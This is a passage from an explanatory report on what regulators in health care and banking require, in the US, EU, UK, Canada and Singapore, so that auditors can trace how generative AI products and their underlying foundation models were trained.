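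The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, criticizes that uncertainty in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) as one of its main complaints. It supports the two axes but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either, and it asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also worries that sharp jumps in regulatory burden would tempt manufacturers to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes I, II and III. For now, an auditor can use the axes to decide which functions deserve the most testing, but not to show that a builder has done enough.

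#### Evaluating the finished device

The FDA would evaluate the device in the form users receive, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The agency doubts that this is practical for a product that accepts any text and can answer in countless ways, so it is considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how medical trainees are examined and supervised.

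The approach would begin with benchmarking, running the device through reusable tests away from patients. The tests could cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and how well the device handles unfamiliar cases. The manufacturer would choose the scope, scoring guides, expert judges and pass marks in advance, much as Basu and colleagues did for their message-sorting tests. Tests of knowledge alone would be a poor safeguard, since standard medical exams barely detected the corruption of GPT-4o.

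Clinical confirmation would then check whether the results hold up in practice. For the hospital assistant, the builder could run old messages through it and compare its labels with what happened to the patients. It could also use shadow deployment, in which the assistant labels live messages but the nurses never see the labels. Or it could have people play patients from a script, ask clinicians to judge how the assistant handled real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA does not suggest that every device needs one. The FDA also asks whether independent organisations could maintain the test data or do part of the assessment, which might make the results easier for a hospital to trust.

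Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which manufacturers already do. A more serious criticism is that pass marks should come from the requirements set at the start of design, but the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. An auditor can ask the builder why each pass mark is high enough for the product's patients.

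The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a case needs escalation. Such tests seem better for an audit, because a single overall score could hide a weakness like the one with dialysis patients.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. Lenz says the device centre has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it. The April radiology decision also suggests reluctance, because the agency cited the limitations of monitoring after sale as one reason to keep premarket review. A builder that offers future monitoring in place of current test results is therefore relying on an arrangement that the FDA has only raised as a question.

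### The proposed master file for foundation models

The FDA cannot learn what the supplier did from tests of the finished device, and the builder may not know either. The agency has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File as a remedy. Device master files, which already exist for other components, let a company give the FDA confidential information without sharing it with the customers who use the component. Brigid Bondoc, a partner at Morrison Foerster, drew a comparison for MedTech Dive with a gel capsule maker, which may want to keep its recipe secret from drug companies even though the FDA needs it to assess their drugs.

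Based on Hall Render's account, the process would work like this:

1. The supplier, or a platform that provides the model, sends the FDA a confidential file about it.
2. A builder that wants to sell a device based on the model asks the file's owner for permission to refer to it.
3. The builder refers to the file in its own premarket submission and supplies evidence about the finished device.
4. The FDA's reviewers consider the file alongside that evidence. The builder does not need to see what is in the file.
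5. The FDA makes a decision about the device. The file does not clear the model for any medical use, and the next builder must still prove that its own device is safe and effective.

The file could describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its supported uses, its known limitations and the ways it fails. It could also include results on health-related benchmarks and for different groups of patients, along with safety guardrails, commitments about updates and whether audit logs are available. That would be far more than most builders can now offer the FDA. But Hall Render's list does not mention intermediate checkpoints or the reward signals used in alignment training, which an investigator would want in order to trace a fault such as sycophancy to its source.

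The files' usefulness to the FDA would depend on how detailed they were. Covington mentions model cards as one way for suppliers to submit the information. If a supplier sent only the card it had already published, the FDA would learn nothing new.

Suppliers have some reasons to take part. One file could serve many builders, which would save repeated work and protect trade secrets from customers. A supplier with a file might also win business from device manufacturers that would otherwise choose a more open model. But the reasons to stay out may be stronger. Medical devices are probably a small market for a company that sells a general-purpose model, and a file would not let it advertise the model as FDA-cleared. A detailed account of training data could create legal risk if a court or regulator later obtained it, and commitments about updates could slow releases. These are guesses, since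 no supplier has yet had to decide.

A master file would give a hospital little direct help. The FDA could read the supplier's account together with the builder's test results, but the hospital would have to negotiate with the companies to see either.

### What companies, clinicians and patients told the FDA

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Industry mostly wants clear rules that build on existing ones. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests. Its members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, whose interests may conflict over a master file because a manufacturer would benefit from a detailed one but the provider would bear the work and risk of producing it.

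Elad Walach, chief executive of the medical AI company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance from the FDA would be helpful but not critical. But Sharif Vakili, who runs UpDoc, a company that uses AI to follow up with patients between visits, worries that without FDA leadership, companies will face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors.

Organisations representing health-care providers want the companies that make these devices to be responsible for their safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. That is a strong argument against leaving evaluation to a hospital that receives only the finished product, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility between the supplier and the builder, since people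 call both "developers". The FDA's approach would leave the burden of proof on the builder, even for faults that began in pretraining data the builder has never seen.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that this does not always happen. She thinks hospitals should also vet the tools and use them responsibly. Academic medical centres such as NYU already do a lot of internal checking, which a small hospital may struggle to match.

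Some patient advocates think the FDA is looking at too few products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. For regulated devices, the Coalition for Health AI urges the FDA, in a comment listed by Targeted News Service, to keep rigorous premarket review and strengthen surveillance after sale. On that view, monitoring should supplement rather than replace the evidence required before sale.

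*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device lobby group AdvaMed considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology says the agency needs to update its pathways. An earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices drew a similar split. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements. A hospital that needs training records soon should require them in its contract rather than wait for the FDA to resolve the argument.

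### Health-record software and international principles

US hospitals may also get information from their electronic health-record system. Since January 2025, a federal certification rule has required developers of certified record systems to show users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. These include the criteria for including patients in the training data, how well the data represent different groups, and whether anyone tested the tool on outside data. The rule applies even to tools that are not medical devices, but it does not make a developer responsible for every outside product that a hospital connects to its records.

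In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. An auditor should check the current rule before relying on it. A hospital that can still see the attributes should save a dated copy, which would still be useful evidence if the developer later stopped displaying them.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which the FDA and other regulators coordinate their work, published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices in January 2025. One is that training data should be independent of test data. For the hospital assistant, this would mean removing duplicate messages and also keeping all of a patient's messages about the same complaint in one set, either training or test. In 2026 the forum released a draft on managing AI over its life cycle. Its documents bind manufacturers only where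 a national regulator adopts them, so an auditor can use them as criteria if the parties agree but cannot treat them as law.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act contains a much more explicit duty to document training. Under the Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic and treatment software does under EU device law. Systems for triaging emergency patients are also high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its builder, has to keep the required records.

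Article 10 covers the quality of training, validation and test data. The provider must address where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what gaps they contain and whether they could produce harmful bias. Article 11 requires technical documentation before the product goes on the market, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. The table applies some of these requirements to the hospital assistant.

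| Subject in Annex IV | What the hospital assistant's builder would need to record |
|---|---|
| Development methods, including the use of third parties' pre-trained systems | Which foundation model and version it used, and how it changed the model through fine-tuning and preference training |
| Origin, scope and selection of training data | Which clinics and years the 40,000 messages came from, and which messages it left out |
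| Labelling and cleaning | The instructions that nurses followed, and any labels that the builder corrected or removed |
| Human oversight | What a nurse sees, and how the nurse can overrule a label |
| Testing | The test data, the measures of accuracy and the possible effects on different groups, with dated and signed reports |

The requirement to describe pre-trained systems from third parties is especially useful because it makes the builder record where its own work began. It does not guarantee a full account of the earlier stages, and the Act sets separate duties for suppliers of general-purpose models.

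Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. These logs cover use, not training, but they can help an auditor recover the conditions in which a failure occurred. To investigate the chest message, for example, the auditor would need the model version, system prompt and retrieved protocol in use at the time. The Act does not list all of these items for a triage tool, so the hospital should ask for them in its contract.

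Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years and make it available to the authorities. Hospitals have no general right to read it, but they receive instructions for use, which must include relevant information about the training and test data where appropriate. A hospital that wants the full Annex IV file will usually have to negotiate for it.

The dates when these duties start may have changed, so an auditor should use the consolidated text of the Act in force on the date of the audit. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists directly, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would move those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under a separate proposal in December 2025, most of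 the duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. A builder preparing for the European market may have begun its Annex IV file early, so it is worth asking for a copy whatever the deadline.

### How much authorised devices disclose

When the FDA authorises a device, it normally publishes a summary of the evidence. This is the easiest record for a hospital to obtain, but it often contains little about how the model was trained. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the source and size of the datasets and the device's performance. The average score was 3.3. Fewer than one in ten summaries gave the source of the training data. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after the FDA and its partners issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

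*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the devices' summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied. About 82% did not report participants' ages. A children's hospital could easily read a summary without learning whether the developer had tested the device on children.

Public records were also sparse in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored public disclosures by the makers of 14 authorised radiology products. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. Training data was among the main gaps. The sample is small, but the range suggests that some companies could disclose much more and stay in business.

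These studies measure only public information, and the FDA may have received much more. A low score is therefore not evidence that a device is unsafe or that its manufacturer kept poor records, but a hospital that sees one should ask the manufacturer for the relevant parts of the full submission.

A public summary may not reveal that a device uses a foundation model. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, compares FDA summaries with what companies have announced elsewhere. The summary for Aidoc's rib-fracture software, cleared in December 2024, refers only to "deep learning", but Aidoc said in a press release that its CARE1 foundation model powered the product. The FDA can have authorised devices like this without having authorised any generative device, because a foundation model can detect a fracture without producing text or images. An auditor who relied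 on the summary would not know to ask about the earlier stage of development, in which a supplier or the same company built the foundation model.

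## Finding out what financial supervisors require

Bank supervisors examine how a bank manages its models overall. They do not usually authorise each model before its first use, although some models that set a bank's minimum capital do need authorisation. The records an auditor can expect to find therefore depend heavily on the bank's own policies. US supervisors loosened their expectations for those policies in April 2026, and their main guidance on models now excludes generative AI.

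### Model risk management

A large bank may use hundreds of models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. Model risk management is the practice of listing those models, documenting how they work, validating them and monitoring them in use. It depends on what supervisors call effective challenge: criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get it fixed. Suppose a bank built its credit-scoring model only on loans from years when few borrowers defaulted. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer might notice and say nothing, so effective challenge requires a reviewer who will report the problem and can delay the launch.

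The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. The review of conceptual soundness, which comes closest to an audit of development stages, examines the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and developmental tests. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

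Outcomes analysis suits a scoring model because the bank eventually learns who repaid. The invented bank assistant, which drafts the reasons for credit decisions, is harder to check this way because no later event shows whether a refusal letter gave the right reason. The bank has to compare the letter with the factors that lowered the applicant's score, which it can do only if it kept a record of those factors.

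### The US guidance of April 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk that bankers know as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Many banks treated it as mandatory. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule that the Federal Reserve should have submitted to Congress.

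On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance (Federal Reserve SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13). The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and its handbook for examining models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls it narrower than the 2011 definition. The bank's credit-scoring model plainly fits the current definition. The agencies exclude generative AI by name, which rules out the assistant. Its status would be doubtful even without that exclusion, because it produces prose.

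The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. How much a bank checks a model should depend on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much business depends on its output. The bank may need only to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

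The agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An auditor therefore can't report a breach merely because a bank departed from SR 26-2. The finding needs a firmer basis, such as a law, a contract or the bank's own policy. Bank policies are worth checking closely because many were written under SR 11-7 and may commit the bank to more than the new guidance recommends.

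The new text also does not list what a model's file should contain, though it describes a model inventory as common industry practice and explains why documentation is useful. The 2011 guidance recommended documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. That is still a sensible test for an auditor to use if the bank agrees to it in advance.

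The guidance for internal auditors is also less detailed than it was. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies replaced a list of audit tasks with the general role of judging whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective.

### Models that a bank buys

SR 26-2 has a separate section on vendor products, which can be complete models, data or parameter values. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods because they are proprietary. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to:

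- understand the product's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance
- have its own staff or an outside party validate the product
- monitor the results and compare them with real outcomes
- document, justify and evaluate any changes made to suit the bank's needs

The last item is the most useful for auditing each stage of development. If a vendor adjusted a scoring model using the bank's own loans, the bank should have a record of what changed and why, even if it knows little about the original model. The same approach would suit the bank assistant, whose builder could document its 25,000 credit files and 5,000 pairs of drafts.

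But the guidance gives banks no rights against vendors. A bank can't use SR 26-2 to make a supplier hand over its training data, reward signals or intermediate checkpoints. It has to negotiate for them, choose another product, or make up for the missing information with its own tests.

### The exclusion of generative AI

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain covered. (Agentic AI can take actions, such as starting a payment, as well as produce text.) The footnote says that a bank's existing risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance.

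The agencies do not define generative AI in the guidance, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers some products. For example, a builder could take a language model, remove the part that writes text and train the rest to output a probability of default. The guidance seems to cover the resulting model because it gives a quantitative estimate and generates nothing, but it was built from a generative model and may have inherited that model's faults. An auditor should ask for the bank's written reasons for treating such a product as in or out of scope.

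When a bank refuses an applicant credit, SR 26-2 covers the scoring model behind the refusal but not the assistant that explains it. A bank that follows the guidance literally might keep extensive validation records on the scoring model and almost nothing on the assistant, although the applicant reads only the assistant's explanation.

The bank can still apply the principles to the assistant. It could write down the assistant's purpose before testing it, add it to the model inventory with the name and version of the foundation model, and give a reviewer outside the project the power to block its release. It could also follow the agencies' advice on aggregate risk, which is to consider faults that could affect several models at once, such as a flaw in a foundation model that the bank's fraud, complaints and credit assistants share.

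A bank that wants more detailed criteria can adopt a voluntary framework. DefenseStorm (2026), a company that sells security services to banks, points to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and to a version for financial firms from the Cyber Risk Institute. Once the bank writes either framework into its policy, an auditor can check whether the bank follows it.

### Duties that still apply

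Banks must operate in a safe and sound manner whatever technology they use, and supervisors can act on an unsafe practice without citing a rule about AI. This duty is so broad that auditors can rarely use it to decide which records to request. Still, a bank that let an untested AI assistant send thousands of refusal letters could have trouble defending itself.

The June 2023 interagency guidance on third-party risk management is more specific. It covers how a bank chooses an outside company, agrees a contract, monitors the work and ends the relationship. Tyche Consulting advises banks to put models they build or tune under their model risk framework and models they rent under their third-party framework. This is a useful first sort, but the two groups overlap, because SR 26-2 also covers vendor models and a rented language model that the bank has fine-tuned belongs in both.

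The 2023 guidance may soon be replaced. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, proposed a replacement on 11 September 2026. On 13 November they extended the comment period. An auditor should check which version applied when the bank signed its contract and which applies now.

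#### Reasons for refusing credit

The most precise duty for the bank assistant comes from consumer law. Wolters Kluwer (2026) lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act among the older laws that still apply when banks use AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

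Suppose the scoring model marks an applicant down for high card balances and two missed payments, but the assistant writes in the refusal letter that her income is insufficient. The refusal may be justified, but the stated reason is wrong, and she might spend a year looking for better-paid work instead of paying off her cards. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. An auditor should check the circular's current status before citing it, but Regulation B is binding either way.

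For consumer credit, a lender generally has to keep the application, the information it used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. Regulation B does not require the lender to keep the assistant's training records. An auditor can still use the required records to sample past refusals and compare each letter with the scoring model's main factors, provided the bank saved those factors. The bank should also save the assistant's draft and the version of the assistant that wrote it, because a credit officer may have corrected the draft before sending it.

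If the assistant repeatedly gave wrong reasons, the auditor would go back to the builder's data. Credit officers sometimes use a stock phrase, and if "insufficient income" appears throughout the 25,000 past files regardless of the real reason, the assistant has learned to do the same. The bank would then need those files to fix the product, even though no rule required it to keep them for that purpose.

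### The missing request for information

When the agencies excluded generative AI, they promised to ask the public about it. In April the OCC said that a request for information would follow "in the near future", covering model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request imposes no new rules but helps agencies decide whether to act (The Daily Record, 2026). The request had not appeared by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm, and there was still no sign of it in early December 2026.

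In March 2021, the agencies made a similar request, asking how financial institutions used and governed AI and what made it hard to develop, adopt and manage, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). Banks had not yet widely adopted large language models, so the answers are little help in understanding the stages in which suppliers train their models.

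Supervisors have been questioning banks directly. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described their approach as "not yet being prescriptive". *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October three US regulators were asking banks about advanced models, including whether they use technology developed in China. A bank may struggle to answer that question about a product it bought. If an American company built the product by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight model, the bank would know only if someone had recorded where the first stage of development took place.

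#### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published guidance for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Despite that title, the guidance covers ordinary chatbots as well as more capable systems, because the agency, following an executive order, now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The guidance states that it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest (OCC, 2026).

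The framework has sixteen components, including vendor risk, testing, documentation and internal audit. Examiners should judge a system by what could go wrong and how freely it can act, not by how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that logic, the risk of the bank assistant depends largely on whether a person checks each letter before it goes out.

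Some of the suggestions concern development records. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may document a system's purpose and link the system's inventory entry to its provenance. Data governance may cover data quality, representativeness and lineage (the path data took from its source to the model), as well as new data from prompts, outputs and user feedback. The OCC also suggests that principles from model risk management may be instructive, so banks have the option of using much of what footnote 3 had set aside.

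The repeated "may" is deliberate. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) stresses that banks do not have to assess themselves against the framework and that it creates no new expectations for them. A bank would still be wise to read the framework, because it shows what an examiner might ask. An auditor can use it to plan interviews, but a missing lineage record does not violate it.

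#### State supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. The guide includes the generative systems that federal model-risk guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). It also covers state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the group's announcement (Targeted News Service). A state bank below the $30 billion threshold could therefore face more detailed questions about its chatbot than about its credit-scoring model.

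### Is the exclusion a gap or deliberate flexibility?

Critics see footnote 3 as a gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies left bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but that figure is weak evidence about banks because it covers every industry and hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. The OCC itself gives a better reason for concern. In a report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), the agency said that banks may consider using generative AI more for "material financial decisions", and it listed poor explainability, data poisoning and unsettled validation methods among the challenges.

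Some politicians want tighter supervision, although federal agencies are loosening it. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to tighten it. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

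Defenders of the exclusion think the agencies were right to wait. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, in American Banker, argues that the technology changes too quickly for a fixed framework, but that banks still have to govern it. On this view, SR 11-7 covered the danger of using bad models, and SR 26-2 adds the danger of not using good ones. A bank that had to repeat a full validation after every change of prompt or model version might never adopt a tool that would have caught more fraud. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

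SR 26-2 is short, general and unenforceable, so the speed of change is a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from it than from a rigid rulebook. Including generative AI would have committed banks to very little, and the guidance's principles on purpose, independent review and vendor data don't depend on the technology. The industry had not asked for an exclusion. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, said the existing principles should apply to banks' use of AI and asked regulators to clarify how.

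The exclusion therefore leaves a gap for anyone auditing the stages of development. Banks remain free to design sensible controls, but two banks using the same supplier's model can keep entirely different records and both be within the guidance.

### Supervisors elsewhere

Several supervisors outside the United States have chosen to include such models. Their documents differ in legal force, and some were still changing when last published, so an auditor should check for the current version.

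Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It covers banks and insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI methods. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with internal models. SS1/23 does not single out generative AI, but its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it can cover a system that drafts letters much more easily.

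The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents, and would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their risk. The consultation ran until the end of January 2026, and MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after the final version is issued.

In the European Union, the insurance authority EIOPA issued an opinion in August 2025 on AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. The European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking law and reported in November 2025 that it saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems apply to AI that scores individuals' credit. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed financial firms' technology contracts since January 2025.

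| Source | Training data | Third-party models | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFI, E-23 | Should be accurate, relevant and representative | Fall within the guideline, alongside OSFI's rules on outside suppliers | Data should be traceable to its source, and the inventory should show where a model came from |
| PRA, SS1/23 | Should suit the intended use and represent the bank's customers or portfolio | The bank should satisfy itself that vendors' validation meets its own standards, and check its own results | The inventory should record unstructured and interconnected data sources |
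| MAS, proposed guidelines | Should be of suitable quality and representative | The institution should assess and manage the risks of AI that it buys | Records should allow others to reproduce and audit the work |
| EIOPA, opinion | Should be complete, accurate and appropriate, with efforts to remove bias | The insurer remains responsible whoever built the system | Records of training and test data should make results traceable |
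| DORA | No specific rule | Contracts for critical or important functions must include rights of access and audit | The firm must keep a register of its technology contracts |

The PRA's approach to vendors is the most demanding on paper. A UK bank that buys a language model should satisfy itself that the vendor validated it to the bank's own standard, which is difficult if the vendor sends only a model card. DORA may help a bank more in practice because it requires audit rights in the contract if the function is critical or important. Those rights also depend on which company signed the contract, so a bank that contracts with the builder may have no direct access to the supplier. None of these documents sets out a full stage-by-stage record of how a supplier trained its model.

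### What banks do in practice

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK financial firms for a report in November 2024. Three quarters already used AI. A third of the uses came from third parties, and foundation models accounted for 17%. Of the firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The report linked the incomplete understanding largely to third-party models. Firms rated their own understanding, so the true level could be lower. The survey is two years old, and the share of foundation models has probably risen.

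In the same year, MAS reviewed AI practices at selected banks in Singapore. Some banks dealt with suppliers' limited disclosure by running their own extra tests and changing their contracts. That is encouraging, but the selected banks may be more careful than average.

The US evidence is mostly about supervisors. In May 2025 the GAO reported that financial regulators were overseeing AI largely through existing laws, guidance and examinations. According to the website State of AI, it found a particular weakness at the NCUA, whose model guidance covered "only interest rate risk modeling". The NCUA also had no legal power to examine credit unions' outside technology suppliers, whereas the banking agencies can examine many of the companies that serve banks. The GAO did this work before SR 26-2, so its report does not reflect that letter's exclusion of generative AI.

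State of AI also draws on reports from consultants and industry groups about what US examiners request. Its list starts with a complete inventory of a bank's AI systems, including those inside third-party products. This evidence is second-hand, and some of the consultants sell inventory software. An auditor can still sensibly start with an inventory, because a bank product's paperwork may omit the foundation model inside, as some medical device summaries do.

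## Obtaining the record of stages that a supplier ran

An inventory can identify the foundation model inside a product, but not how the supplier trained it. To learn that, an auditor can read what the supplier publishes, use the documents that EU law entitles builders to receive, and negotiate for the rest by contract. For most commercial models, the published and legally required documents give a rough outline of the data and very little about alignment training.

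### What the EU AI Act entitles each party to see

The Act has separate rules for suppliers of foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a supplier must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request
- give builders (the Act's "downstream providers") enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act
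- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Suppliers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duties began, so an older model inside a hospital product may lawfully have no summary until then.

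Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the information that authorities can see. This includes the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and how the supplier obtained, selected and cleaned its data. The annex mentions alignment and fine-tuning by name only in a section on models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

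Builders get much less information. *Annex XII*, on the European Commission's site, has a heading for a description of the model's development, but the items listed under it are the tools needed to integrate the model, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of its data. A supplier could cover all of these without mentioning that alignment training took place.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published by the European Commission, offers suppliers a standard way to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a box beside each item showing whether that item is meant for builders, national authorities or the AI Office. The table combines this information with the public summary.

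| Information | Public | Builders | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, and any model it was adapted from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of data source, such as web pages, user data or synthetic data | Yes, with some sources named | Yes, as ticked boxes | Yes |
| Amount of training data | A broad range | Only the public range | A figure |
| How the supplier cleaned and processed the data | Only some measures, on copyright and illegal content | A general description | A general description |
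| How the supplier selected and labelled the data | Little | No | Yes |
| The main stages of training and what each optimises for | No | No | Yes |
| Checks for bias in the data | No | No | Yes |

For an audit of development stages, the biggest gap in the form is the missing box beside the description of training stages. The authorities may not get much either, because the recommended length for that description is 400 words, and the form's example covers pretraining and preference training in three sentences. The AI Office can ask for more if its work requires it, and can make requests on behalf of a national authority that is assessing a high-risk product built on another company's model. A regulator could therefore learn things about the hospital assistant's foundation model that the assistant's builder never sees, much as the FDA could under its proposed master file.

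#### Asking for more within 14 days

The most useful part of the Code for a builder is the right to request additional information from a supplier that has signed it. The supplier must publish a contact address for these requests and provide the information, normally within 14 days. The builder has to show that it needs the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets.

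A supplier is more likely to answer a narrow request than a demand for all the alignment data. The hospital assistant's builder might ask whether users' ratings affected the model's training, and whether the supplier tested how the model responds when a patient insists that a symptom is harmless. It should link the questions to a duty under the Act, such as describing third-party models in its Annex IV file. *Recital 101*, in the European Commission's edition, acknowledges that builders also need information for their duties under "other regulations", but Article 53 and the Code mention only the Act. A builder that cites only a bank's model policy would have a weaker case.

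Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The builder should therefore ask for the version that matches the model in its product, which may not be the latest. A hospital or bank that only uses the product has no right under the Code to ask for the documentation and would have to send its questions through the builder.

#### Suppliers with fewer duties

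The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. All four must still comply with the Act, but they can do so in another way, and the 14-day promise does not bind them.

Suppliers of open models do not have to document them for authorities or builders unless the models pose systemic risk. This exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence, with their weights and basic information about them. A bank could download such a model and test it freely, yet have no right to a description of how it was trained. The supplier must still publish the summary of training content.

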